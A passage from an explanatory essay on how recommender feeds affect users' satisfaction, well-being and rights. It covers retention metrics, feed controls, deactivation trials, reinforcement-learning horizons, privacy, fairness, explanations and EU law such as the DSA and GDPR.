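This method is cheaper than recruiting people and lets researchers change one detail of a profile, such as age, while keeping the persona's behaviour the same. But an AI agent has no preferences of its own, so the audit updates the findings about content but not those about what users want. The audit also predates the code X published in 2026.

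### Does retention show that people are satisfied?

Companies often judge usefulness by retention, which measures whether people keep returning over weeks or months. In Tech Policy Press's interview *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Jonathan Stray argues that someone who comes back to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it.

Engagement ranking does well by this standard. Several platforms told the workshop that people on long-running chronological feeds spent much less time on the platform and returned less often. On Twitter, people the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. But these comparisons do not isolate the effect of ranking by engagement, because the normal feeds also used measures of quality and other terms.

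Retention is better evidence of usefulness than a click, but it is still a proxy. In the model of the two selves, a user returns whenever a visit is worth more than nothing, so the feed worth 6 and the feed worth 18 in the table above would both retain them. In practice a more valuable feed will keep more people, because some users have better alternatives than others. People may also stay because their friends are there, or because they would lose an audience by leaving.

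Its main advantage is that it can reveal when early engagement figures point the wrong way, as the fall in clicks did when YouTube turned to watch time in 2012. Two more cases from Cunningham and colleagues give some idea of how long this takes:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube demotes "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time recovered by three months and rose above the holdout group's |
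| Facebook removes some quality terms from the ranking for a random group | Views up about 0.4% after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |

The Facebook terms with the biggest effect had demoted clickbait and "ad farms", pages that exist mainly to show advertisements. A launch test of two or three weeks would have wrongly led YouTube to keep promoting trashy videos and Facebook to drop its quality terms. A plausible explanation is that people enjoy, or at least click on, such content for a while, then gradually lose interest in a service that keeps offering it.

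These are some of the most useful results in the field, but outsiders cannot check them properly. The YouTube figures come from the company's own accounts, and the Facebook ones from leaked documents and a journalist's book. Companies may also be more willing to discuss cases in which quality helped the business. The experiments in the table measured watch time and activity, which are close to retention but not the same.

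Even over months, how much people use a platform and how they rate the experience can diverge. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the browser-extension experiment on three platforms, Stray and colleagues found that the alternative rankings increased active time on X by 0.32 minutes a day but reduced it by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit. Across the platforms, participants reported slightly worse experiences. An operator that looked only at time on X would have counted the change as an improvement for users.

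Platforms could bring stated preferences directly into the ranking by predicting how users would answer surveys. Several platforms at the workshop said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though not all did. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this. Overall satisfaction is harder to influence. When Facebook changed its ranking in 2018 to favour interactions between people, the number of users reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by only 0.5%.

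### Controls that few people use

Users can also state their preferences without a survey, by muting a word, hiding a post or choosing topics. Most platforms at the workshop said that no more than a few percent of users use controls other than following accounts. One platform increased participation as much as tenfold by making controls more prominent.

Rarely used controls can still improve the feed for everyone. At Facebook, people gave negative feedback only about 0.5% as often as positive reactions. The company trained a model on actions such as tapping the X in the corner of a post, and used its predictions in the ranking. A 2022 analysis found that the "worth your time" survey measure then rose by 3.3% and the prevalence of viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. The operator has to guard against organised groups that report or hide an opponent's posts to make them less visible, for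 example by limiting how much such feedback counts.

A feed control may make people more satisfied even if it doesn't work. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues gave people an experimental feed with settings that either worked or behaved randomly. People were more satisfied when the feed had settings, whether or not they worked, and often blamed themselves when the feed did not behave as they expected. To show that a control works, an operator therefore has to check whether the feed changes as users asked, because their satisfaction with the control is not enough evidence.

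Newer controls accept written instructions. The workshop participants suggested in 2024 that generative AI might help because people's wishes are too varied for a fixed menu, but they doubted that users who ignore a simple button would write whole sentences. Meta has since tried it on three of its products. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced a page where people can read an AI-generated summary of their supposed interests and type in topics they want more or less of. The page applied only to short videos when it launched in December 2025, and covered the main feed by June 2026. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Facebook introduced a chatbot prompt for its main feed and videos on 13 October 2026. When someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked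 or disliked about it, which could make a single tap less ambiguous.

On Threads, Meta's text-based network, people can make a request to the algorithm in a public post, and the request lasts three days. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* notes that Meta did not disclose how it weighs these requests against other signals.

### When instructions and later behaviour disagree

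That weighting matters when someone acts against their own instruction. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, reports that Facebook combines written instructions with its existing signals. Suppose a request for fewer disaster videos takes 0.20 off such a video's ranking score. During a flood, the user watches several of them, and the predicted engagement for the next one rises by 0.25. Disaster videos now rank at least as high as they did before the request, which the user never withdrew.

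When a user keeps watching videos they asked to see less of, there are reasons to trust the later behaviour over the instruction. Interests change, people forget settings they chose months ago, and the system may have misunderstood the request. But the user may have given the instruction because they expected to be tempted. If so, each video they watch is an example of the impulse they wanted help with, and a system that treats it as a change of mind will recommend more of what they were trying to avoid.

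Trattner, who researches news recommenders, proposes that the answer should depend on what the person asked for. The system can keep adjusting how it applies "show me less" as it learns. An explicit pause or removal should last for its stated period unless the user deliberately ends it, and reading one related article should not count as ending it. The request should also have a clear scope. Someone who pauses recommended disaster videos may still want to follow a local newspaper and find its flood coverage through search. In the pipeline, a pause or removal would act as a filter, which engagement cannot outweigh, and "show me less" would be a negative term in the score.

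This seems right for most cases, though it relies more on the classifier that decides what counts as a disaster video. Trattner would have the platform show how it interpreted a request so that the user can correct it. If later behaviour strongly suggests that the user has changed their mind, the system could ask. Outsiders could test whether an excluded topic returns early and whether "show me less" reduces a topic's frequency compared with a suitable baseline. None of this helps people who never open the settings, so the default feed still needs to serve them well.

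### Proposals for better feeds

Moehring and colleagues want to make several of these practices compulsory. A working group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre in Washington, wrote *Better Feeds* with American law in mind. It proposes that platforms:

- publish the data and weights their recommenders use, how they measure long-term value to users, and the measurements by which they judge their own product teams
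- offer a choice of recommenders, at least one of them designed for long-term value, and make that the default for minors
- let people say what they do and do not want recommended, and honour it
- run holdout experiments of at least 12 months, publish the overall results and submit them to an independent audit.

A year-long holdout would have caught the recovery on YouTube and perhaps some of the decline on Facebook. The group opposes treating a chronological feed as the main alternative to engagement ranking. Such a feed rewards people who post constantly, and it makes little sense for services like Netflix or Spotify. On Twitter, people with chronological feeds also saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" posts as a share of what they viewed.

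The information scientist Gary Marchionini took up the group's central aim in *Recommender Systems Should Drive Feeds That Consider Long-term Value to People*. In *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms*, the R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues against legislation of this general kind, saying that many attempts to regulate feeds threaten free speech and invite government control over the flow of information. American courts have taken such concerns seriously. Moehring and colleagues themselves note that judges have blocked several state laws, including some that require disclosure. A company could adopt the proposals voluntarily, but without a legal requirement it would have less reason to publish embarrassing results.

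The proposals also let the platform decide what "long-term value" means. *Better Feeds* lists long-term retention among the clear signals of what users want, and a company could choose it as its only measure. The company then could not detect users who return every day but wish they did not. Publishing survey answers from the same holdout groups, including how much of their time people regret, would show where retention differs from what users want.

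## Well-being: effects on users' lives over months

A person can be glad they watched every video they saw this month and still be sleeping badly and seeing less of their friends. Most of what affects well-being happens outside the app, and a recommender's influence may take months to appear. This makes well-being harder to measure and build into a ranking than usefulness.

### What counts as well-being

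In their synthesis, Stray and colleagues report little consensus on a definition. Governments long relied on objective figures such as employment and crime, and researchers now also ask people about their lives. The narrowest definition covers only how someone feels at the moment. Life satisfaction is a judgement about life as a whole. The widest definitions add relationships, health and a sense of purpose. Each would lead to a different product:

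| Definition | What an operator might ask | What the feed might favour |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary feeling | How do you feel right now? | Funny or soothing videos |
| Life satisfaction | Are the conditions of your life good? | Help with lasting aims, such as a language course |
| Wider umbrella | How are your friendships, health and sense of purpose? | A local choir, even if rehearsals take people away from the app |

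Aims such as better mood and greater life satisfaction can conflict. Comedy clips at midnight may improve someone's mood but keep them awake, while a language course may be frustrating for weeks before they benefit from it. An operator can measure mood by asking a question after each session, but needs surveys over months to measure life satisfaction.

How researchers define well-being also affects what they find. Stray and colleagues cite a study of more than 2,000 college students in which social media use was associated with higher life satisfaction and more trust in other people. Other studies link it to depression and anxiety, perhaps because users compare themselves with people who seem better off. These findings do not necessarily contradict each other, because they concern different outcomes.

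### Asking about it inside a product

The WHO-5 is a short scale from the 1990s that researchers have tested in many languages. WHO (2024) has republished it with scoring instructions. People say how often five statements were true of them over the past two weeks, from "all of the time" (5 points) to "at no time" (0). Here are one person's invented answers:

| Statement | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
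| I have felt cheerful and in good spirits | More than half of the time | 3 |
| I have felt calm and relaxed | Less than half of the time | 2 |
| I have felt active and vigorous | Less than half of the time | 2 |
| I woke up feeling fresh and rested | Some of the time | 1 |
| My daily life has been filled with things that interest me | Most of the time | 4 |

The total is 12 out of 25, and multiplying by four gives a score of 48 out of 100. A score below 50 may be a reason to assess someone for a condition such as depression.

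An operator could send these questions to the same random sample of users every three months and compare people who have a new ranking with a holdout group. It should also contact people who no longer open the app, since they may have left because it made them unhappy, or may be happier without it. A survey inside the feed would miss them and may also get few answers. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues put one question a week into participants' feeds, sometimes asking whether the platform had made them angry, sad or disgusted that day. They found no significant effects, possibly because of the low response rate.

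Their longer surveys used the WHO-5 but left out the answer option "less than half of the time". This does not bias comparisons between groups, but the scores can't be compared with the usual cut-off. A company would need WHO's permission to use the WHO-5, because the free licence covers only non-commercial use. It should decide in advance how to respond to very low scores, and keep the answers out of its advertising systems.

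### People who use social media more, and people who stop

Shakya and Christakis (2017), in *Association of Facebook Use With Compromised Well-Being*, followed more than 5,000 American adults over several years. An increase of one standard deviation (SD) in activities such as liking posts was associated with a drop of 5–8% of an SD in self-reported mental health. Following the same people helps to rule out lasting differences between heavy and light users as the explanation, but an event such as a divorce could still make someone both unhappier and more active online.

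Researchers can test how a platform affects well-being by choosing at random who stops using it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Deactivation raised subjective well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations in a sample of 1,661 people. People who deactivated also spent more time with others offline.

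Before the 2020 election, two of the same researchers later ran a much larger experiment with Meta, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). The team recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered 27% of participants $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and the rest $25 to deactivate for only the first week. Both groups therefore experienced deactivation, which made people less likely to report feeling better just because they thought they were supposed to. Participants later said how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the previous four weeks.

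The longer break improved an index of these feelings by 0.060 SD for Facebook and 0.041 SD for Instagram. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing many outcomes. A randomly chosen person from the Facebook group with the longer break would score better than one from the other Facebook group about 52% of the time. For comparison, the average psychological intervention in an earlier review improved emotional state by 0.27 SD.

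Allcott and colleagues also applied standard non-experimental methods to their data and got results that were wrong in unpredictable directions. This is a reason for caution about the 5–8% figure, and equally about correlations that make social media look beneficial.

Reviews that pool smaller trials mostly report larger effects. Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, combined 32 articles with 5,544 participants and found an average improvement of 0.17 SD (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.27). Liu, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Am I Happier Without You?*, estimated an improvement of about 0.23 from 20 trials. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* found a reduction of 0.28 in depressive symptoms. However, *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) found no significant effect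 on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction.

The articles in Burnell's review averaged fewer than 200 participants. Small trials that find no effect are less likely to be published, which can inflate a pooled average. Many participants also expect a break to help, which can inflate the benefits they report. The larger effects may still be partly real, since some trials restricted several platforms at once and the Meta experiment restricted only one. The most reliable estimate for five extra weeks away from a single platform seems to be 0.04 to 0.06 SD.

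### Why these studies do not isolate the recommender

Someone who deactivates Facebook loses the ranked feed, but also friends' photographs, groups, notifications and an audience for their own posts. The improvement could come from losing any of these. Phone records from the Meta experiment also showed that people spent most of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, on other apps. The experiment therefore largely compared one set of apps with another, and some of the replacement apps also had recommenders.

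Social media may also do harm without a ranked feed. Allcott and colleagues cite evidence that Facebook worsened students' mental health as it spread through American colleges in 2004 and 2005, when it had no news feed.

Research on habits raises the same difficulty. In another experiment by Allcott and colleagues, summarised in Stray and colleagues' synthesis, people who had temporarily cut down on social media continued to use it less afterwards, which suggests that use is partly a habit. People who could set limits on their future screen time also used social media less, which suggests that they had been using it more than they wanted to. But researchers have found similar tendencies in television viewers, even though a broadcast channel shows everyone the same programmes, so personalisation may not be the cause.

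Trials of quitting also provide little evidence about what happens when a whole generation joins. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, points to three differences. The trials study people who quit after years of use, and some effects, such as a habit of comparing themselves with others, may persist after they quit. The trials last weeks rather than years, and they remove one person from a network that everyone else still uses. A teenager who quits alone may miss invitations, and even one who never joined may be affected by what classmates see and feel.

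Small effects in these trials therefore do not rule out a large effect from mass adoption, though they are not evidence for one. Felton recommends trials that randomise whole groups of connected people, as platforms can do when they test a new ranking.

To isolate the recommender's effect, researchers have to leave people on the platform and change only the ranking. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge did this for six months and found no effect on well-being.

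### What platforms have tried

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would aim for "meaningful social interactions" instead of relevant content. The stated reason was well-being. Some research suggested that people benefit from contact with those they care about, but not from passively reading or watching.

Facebook then needed signals that an interaction was meaningful. It used a point system, which Hagey and Horwitz (2021) described from internal documents in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead.* A like counted for 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without text for 5, and a substantial comment or reshare for 30, with adjustments for how the people were connected. The points did not distinguish a long comment that consoled a friend from one that started a quarrel. Company researchers warned that political parties and publishers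 were turning to outrage to gain attention, and that misinformation and toxic content were especially common among reshares. In 2021, according to Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook stopped using predicted comments or shares to boost political posts.

The change did not measurably improve well-being either. A 2018 internal survey of 100,000 people found no difference between users who had the new ranking and a six-month holdout. Facebook also found little or no change in whether users thought their feed showed them people who mattered to them.

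Instagram tried a smaller intervention, hiding the number of likes on posts. An internal study found that this reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general well-being.

Cunningham and colleagues report that one platform at a workshop concluded that "a narrow scope works". For example, a company can reduce unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers and check that teenagers notice, but making teenagers happier in general is much harder. This is an argument for operators to choose a specific part of well-being that their product clearly affects.

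### Small effects or weak measurement?

Workshop participants agreed that changes to ranking usually move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 SD after one to six months. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.02 SD, a company would need about 39,000 survey answers in each group. Ordinary product tests rarely collect that many, so a null result from one of them is only weak evidence that a change had no effect.

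The 2018 Facebook survey is more informative. If its 100,000 respondents were split evenly, it could have detected a difference as small as about 0.02 SD. If only 5,000 were in the holdout, the smallest detectable difference would be about 0.04 SD. Either way, a major change to the ranking probably had a small average effect on this measure.

Random noise in the answers is not enough to explain this. Noise makes a standardised effect look smaller, but the three-question index in the Meta experiment was fairly consistent, with a reliability of nearly 0.8, so a true effect of 0.05 SD would appear as about 0.044.

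A more serious possibility is that the questions do not cover what changed. The WHO-5, for example, has no questions about loneliness or envy. An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If a new ranking improved well-being by 0.2 SD for one user in ten and did nothing for the rest, the average improvement would be 0.02 SD. Several platforms said they often see large differences between countries, age groups, and frequent and occasional users, though others found such differences rare. An operator should therefore choose in advance which groups to examine.

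The evidence points to small average effects from the changes that platforms and researchers have tried. Few of those changes were aimed mainly at well-being, and the best-known exception used a poor proxy for it. These results therefore do not show how much a ranking designed around a better measure could achieve.

### Rewarding outcomes months away

Stray and colleagues regard long-term well-being as a major open problem, partly because operators do not know how to optimise for outcomes that are months or years away. One candidate is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which sequences of choices lead to the most reward:

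1. The system takes in what it knows about the user, such as recent activity.
2. It chooses some posts.
3. It receives a reward, such as 1 point if the person returns the next day or a number of points for a good survey answer.
4. It updates its estimate of how much reward, now and later, follows from such a choice for such a user.

Instead of the immediate response, reinforcement learning tries to maximise a longer total:

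total = reward today + *γ* × reward tomorrow + *γ*² × reward the day after + …

The discount *γ* (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much future outcomes count. With a daily discount of 0.9, an outcome 90 days away keeps 0.9⁹⁰, or about 0.008%, of its weight, so it would have to be about 13,000 times as large as a benefit today to matter as much. With a discount of 0.99, it keeps about 40%. A team can therefore truthfully say that its system optimises for the long term while using a discount that gives very little weight to anything beyond a few weeks.

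Even with a higher discount, engineers still have to work out which posts caused the outcome. Someone who sees 100 posts a day will have seen 9,000 by the time they answer a quarterly survey, and their answer also reflects their job, their health and the weather. Engineers can look for an earlier signal that predicts the later outcome. One platform at the workshop suggested asking people about their last session as a useful intermediate measure, though Goodhart's law would apply to the answers once the system optimised for them.

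### When the system changes what people want

A system that plans ahead can also increase its reward by changing the user. Suppose an app shows one video a day and earns 1 point for each click. The user has a 60% chance of clicking on a gardening video. For an angry political video the chance is only 20% at first, but each one they see raises it by five percentage points, up to 90%. The expected totals for always showing one kind are:

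| Daily discount | Gardening | Angry politics |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.99 | 60 | 85 |

Over the shorter horizon, the system gets more clicks by recommending gardening. Over the longer one, it gets more by recommending political anger, because it loses clicks for only a week or so and ends up with a user who clicks on political anger nine times out of ten. This can happen without anyone intending it, since clicks count equally whether they come from the user's original interests or from ones the app has created. Replacing clicks with survey answers would not remove the problem entirely, because a system could also learn to make people easier to satisfy.

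Recommenders can change people's tastes without manipulating them. People discover jazz through a recommender and are glad of it, so a rule against changing preferences would forbid much of what makes recommenders useful. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a more limited test. A model trained on past behaviour estimates users' preferences and predicts how a new recommender would change them. The method then compares this change with the one predicted under recommenders that the designers consider safe, and penalises the new system if the two differ too much. In simulations, the penalised system avoided manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement.

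The designers have to make a value judgement about what counts as safe. A chronological feed also changes people's interests, in whatever direction their friends' posts happen to lead.

Simulations can show that an algorithm would exploit a weakness if users had it, and whether a remedy would then work, but not that real people have the weakness, because researchers write the rules by which the simulated users change. In the example above, the result depends on the five-point rise. If each political video raised the chance of a click by only half a point, gardening would win by 60 to 57 even with a discount of 0.99. Stray and colleagues describe a similar gap between models and reality. Several simulations suggested that optimising for engagement would narrow what people see, but studies of actual news personalisation have not found its selections less varied than those of human editors.

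To test whether recommenders change users' interests, an operator could give randomly chosen groups different recommenders for several months, then show everyone the same unpersonalised selection and compare what they choose. It could also ask users whether they are happy with how their interests have changed, which their choices alone would not reveal.

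## Legal and human rights: privacy, fairness, explanation and choice

If a new ranking improves people's mood but makes them sleep a little less, its operator can weigh one effect against the other. Rights restrict such trade-offs. If a shopping app infers a customer's illness from their browsing and reveals it to their family, the company has wronged that customer, and higher sales do not make up for it.

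### A limit on the ranking score

In a weighted sum such as a ranking score, a large enough gain in one term can offset a loss in any other. Suppose a shop's product rankings score 0.62 on average when the system guesses whether a customer is pregnant, and 0.55 when it doesn't. If engineers subtract a penalty of 0.05 for guessing, the system still guesses, because 0.57 is higher than 0.55. A penalty of 0.10 stops it until a better model raises the score with the guess to 0.70.

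The alternative is a constraint, under which the system picks the highest-scoring ranking from those that do not use the guess, however accurate it is. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick called moral limits of this kind "side constraints".

Few rights are absolute. Human rights law allows a state to restrict privacy or expression if the restriction has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is necessary and proportionate. People can therefore disagree about whether a restriction is justified, but some reasons, such as increasing clicks, cannot justify one. Human rights treaties bind states rather than companies, whose enforceable duties come mainly from legislation.

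Stray and colleagues point out that privacy, transparency, accessibility and accountability matter largely because they serve more basic principles, such as justice and respect for people's autonomy. Designers can therefore check their work against these principles. For example, an explanation that doesn't help anyone make a choice or contest a decision does little for autonomy, even if it meets legal requirements.

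### Privacy: what a recommender knows and what it gives away

Privacy concerns about recommenders include what the system knows or infers about a person and what it directly discloses to others, as when an app shows someone's friends what they have watched. Removing names from data does not reliably prevent disclosure. After Netflix released the film ratings of nearly 500,000 unnamed subscribers, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed in 2008 that someone who knew eight of a subscriber's ratings and their approximate dates could single out that subscriber's record in 99% of cases, even if two of the ratings were wrong.

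The third meaning concerns what recommendations to one person reveal about another. Suppose an observer knows from Ana's public reviews that she bought five obscure books. If a guide to divorce then moves up the "customers also bought" lists of all five on the same morning, the observer can infer that Ana probably bought it. In 2011 Joseph Calandrino and colleagues demonstrated attacks of this kind on several real websites, using only public information.

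Differential privacy limits this third kind of leak. Engineers add randomness so that the system's output would be almost as likely if one person's data were missing:

P(output with Ana's data) ≤ e^*ε* × P(same output without Ana's data)

The same must hold with the two sides swapped, for every person and every possible output. A smaller *ε* (epsilon) means stronger protection. To apply this to a recommender that counts how many people watched each pair of videos, engineers can add a random number to each count. If one person can change only one count, and only by 1, the standard method gives these results:

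| *ε* | Typical size of the noise (standard deviation) | Highest level to which an observer's 50% suspicion can rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 | 52% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 73% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 99% |

A company's claim that it uses differential privacy therefore means little unless the company also states *ε* and what the guarantee protects. Someone who has watched 100 videos contributes to 4,950 pairs of videos. To protect their whole history at an *ε* of 1, this method needs noise with a standard deviation of about 7,000. If the system uses only ten videos from each person, each person contributes to 45 pairs and the standard deviation falls to about 64. Repeated releases weaken the guarantee, since thirty daily updates at an *ε* of 0.1 can add up to an *ε* of 3.

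Noise of 64 barely changes the count for a pair of videos with 5,000 shared viewers, but it swamps the count for a pair with 12. The noise therefore mostly harms people with unusual tastes and the creators who serve them. The average loss of accuracy can still be small, as Frank McSherry and Ilya Mironov found in 2009 when they adapted several leading methods for predicting Netflix ratings to include such noise.

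Differential privacy does not stop a company from using Ana's own history to guess that she is getting divorced. To prevent that, the company has to collect less data, forbid certain inferences or do the final ranking on her phone. These measures can also block helpful inferences. Stray and colleagues give the example of a disease that a platform could infer early enough to help the user. They suggest letting people control whether and how a platform infers things about them, though this depends on people finding and understanding the setting.

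### Fairness to viewers, to providers and to both

In 2017 the recommender systems researcher Robin Burke distinguished fairness to viewers from fairness to providers, the people and firms whose items the system recommends. Some systems have to be fair to both.

Users want recommendations as good as other people's, but average satisfaction can rise even as a service gets worse for one group. Suppose a music service satisfies 80% of its majority-language listeners and 50% of a minority that makes up a tenth of the audience, for an average of 77%. A new model that satisfies 82% of the majority and 45% of the minority raises the average to 78.3%. To prevent this, the operator can reject any model that makes the worst-served group worse off, though it will sometimes have to forgo an improvement for everyone else.

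Providers want a fair share of attention, but small differences in relevance can produce large differences in exposure. Suppose two songs have relevance scores of 0.80 and 0.78, and the system always ranks the more relevant song first. Under a common formula for estimating attention, 1 ÷ log₂(position + 1), the second position gets 0.63 times as much attention as the first. The second song therefore gets 37% less exposure, although it is only 2.5% less relevant.

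Varying the order between visits fixes this. If the first song is on top with probability *p*, the average exposures are:

first song: *p* + 0.63(1 − *p*)

second song: 0.63*p* + (1 − *p*)

Setting the ratio of the two songs' exposures to 0.80 ÷ 0.78 gives a *p* of about 0.53. The first song gets an exposure of 0.825 and the second 0.805, in proportion to their relevance. Listeners lose only about 0.3% of the exposure-weighted relevance. In 2018, Ashudeep Singh and Thorsten Joachims developed a general version of this method for longer lists.

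Proportional exposure is not always possible. If the second song's relevance were 0.40, it would deserve half the first song's exposure, but it would get 0.63 times as much even if it were always ranked second. The method also relies on relevance scores, which usually come from past behaviour. A musician whom the system has rarely shown may have a low score for that reason alone, and dividing exposure in proportion to the scores would preserve the disadvantage. Proportion to relevance is also only one idea of fairness. The archivists at Monasterium.net, for example, argued about whether every collection deserved equal representation.

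In 2020, Gourab Patro and colleagues proposed FairRec to serve both users and providers. It first sets aside a minimum number of slots for each provider's items, and users take turns picking from these items. It then fills the remaining slots with the items each user would like best. If a user prefers someone else's list to their own, removing a single item from that list is enough to end the preference. Because of the guarantee to providers, users receive some items they like less.

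Only some of these claims are rights. A songwriter may deserve more exposure without having a legal right to it, but hiding job or housing adverts from people because of their race or sex can be unlawful discrimination. In 2022 Meta settled a case in which the US Department of Justice alleged that Meta's algorithms discriminated in choosing who saw housing adverts. Meta agreed to build a system that compares the people who see an advert with those eligible to see it, then adjusts delivery to reduce differences in sex and estimated race or ethnicity. The targets for the end of 2023 covered the vast majority of housing adverts. The difference was to be at most 10% for sex in 91.7% of those adverts, and at most 10% for estimated race or ethnicity in 81% of them.

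Meta could not set this limit aside to earn more revenue, but the limit was looser than it might appear, since a fifth of the adverts could miss the target for race. It also brought fairness into conflict with privacy, because Meta did not know its users' race and had to estimate it to measure discrimination.

### What an explanation can explain

Stray and colleagues distinguish explaining a recommendation to the user who receives it from disclosing data about the whole system to researchers, regulators or auditors. A full list of ranking weights may be valuable to an auditor without helping a user understand why their feed is full of videos about knee surgery.

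The simplest way to explain a weighted sum is to list its largest terms. A viewer might learn that a video ranked highly because the system predicted they would share it, but not why the system predicted that. The prediction usually comes from a neural network, whose workings are hard to express as reasons.

A counterfactual explanation identifies what in a person's history led to a recommendation. The system removes something from the history, ranks the candidates again and checks whether the result changes. Suppose a video about knee surgery scores 0.50 and the runner-up, about gardening, scores 0.44. Without one earlier search for "knee pain", the surgery video scores 0.41 and the gardening video ranks first. The system can then tell the viewer that this search put the surgery video first and offer to forget it. Many of the users Chen and colleagues interviewed in China ignored vague explanations,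 but some wanted to know what data the system had used, which this method shows.

Finding which past actions led to a recommendation takes a lot of computation. For a history of 200 actions, testing each action alone takes 200 extra rankings, and testing every pair takes another 19,900. Engineers can use approximations or compute explanations only on request. They may instead have a language model write a plausible reason, but that reason can be false, and someone who acts on a false reason will find that the feed doesn't change. Operators can check an explanation by deleting the supposed cause from the history and seeing whether the recommendation disappears.

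Explanations can also conflict with privacy and with efforts to prevent manipulation. "Because Ana watched this" reveals what Ana watched. Disclosing the precise weights used to rank posts helps outsiders check a system, but it also helps people write posts that exploit it.

### Freedom of expression

Every ranking puts most posts too low for most people to see, so freedom of expression cannot include a right to a high position. It can still protect authors from hidden or arbitrary penalties and protect readers' access to lawful speech, but it is difficult to tell a penalty from an ordinary low score.

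An operator can protect authors by recording each deliberate demotion, telling the author the reason and letting them appeal. Suppose a classifier checks a million posts, of which 10,000 are hateful. It catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, so it demotes 9,000 hateful posts and 19,800 harmless ones. If authors appeal one in twenty of these demotions and each review takes five minutes, staff need 120 hours. Notices also help spammers learn how to avoid the classifier, but without them, most people whose harmless posts were demoted would never know.

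In the European Union, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to give such notices, with reasons, when they remove or demote a post because it is illegal or breaks their terms. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled against X for restricting the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, without adequately explaining why. The duty probably does not cover a small negative weight on angry posts in general, because the weight reflects a preference about quality rather than enforcing a rule. An operator could reduce the reach of lawful speech this way without notifying anyone.

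Platforms also claim freedom of expression for themselves. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court reasoned that a platform is expressing itself when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards. The Court did not decide whether this applies to algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour. In the United States, an operator that builds values into its ranking may therefore have a stronger defence against regulation than one that only maximises clicks.

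### What European law requires

Most of the relevant rules come from three EU laws. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms, with extra duties for the largest. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the use of personal data. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits the power of a few very large companies designated as gatekeepers, such as Amazon and Meta.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What it means for a recommender |
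|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 27 | Online platforms, except small firms | Explain the main parameters and their relative importance in the terms of service; make any choice of ranking easy to reach |
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Platforms with at least 45 million EU users | Assess systemic risks every year and before critical changes; take reasonable, proportionate steps to reduce them |
| DSA, Article 37 | The same platforms | Pay for a yearly independent audit |
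| DSA, Article 38 | The same platforms | Offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling |
| GDPR, Article 9 | Almost anyone who processes personal data | Do not use data that reveal health, religion, politics or sexual orientation, except on limited grounds such as explicit consent |
| GDPR, Article 21 | Firms that rely on their "legitimate interests" to use data | Stop if the person objects, unless there are compelling grounds to continue |
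| DMA, Article 6(5) | Gatekeepers, for the services the Commission has designated | Do not rank their own products above similar ones from others; apply fair and transparent conditions |

Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to explain in general how their recommender systems work, but not to give a reason for each recommendation. Article 38 requires an alternative that does not use profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their interests. The alternative does not have to be a chronological feed, so a list of the most popular videos in the country would qualify.

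The GDPR limits what firms may infer about people as well as what they may collect. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data count as sensitive if they indirectly reveal something like sexual orientation. Inferring a user's sexual orientation from their viewing therefore has much the same legal status as asking for it. In 2023 the same court doubted that Facebook needed to personalise content to provide a social network, which makes it harder for a platform to justify personalisation as part of its contract with users. Article 25 of the GDPR requires firms to build data protection into a system from the time they decide how it will process data.

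The DMA still lets a gatekeeper rank its own product first if it ranks all products on the same terms. A regulator with access to the system could test for compliance by changing only the seller's name and checking whether the product's rank changes.

Enforcement has slowly reached the design of recommenders. The first fine under the DSA, €120 million for X in December 2025, concerned verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, not ranking. In January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation of X to the risks of its recommender, including the move to one based on Grok. In February it preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the DSA, citing endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and the highly personalised recommender. It suggested that TikTok would need to change its basic design. TikTok can respond before any final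 decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

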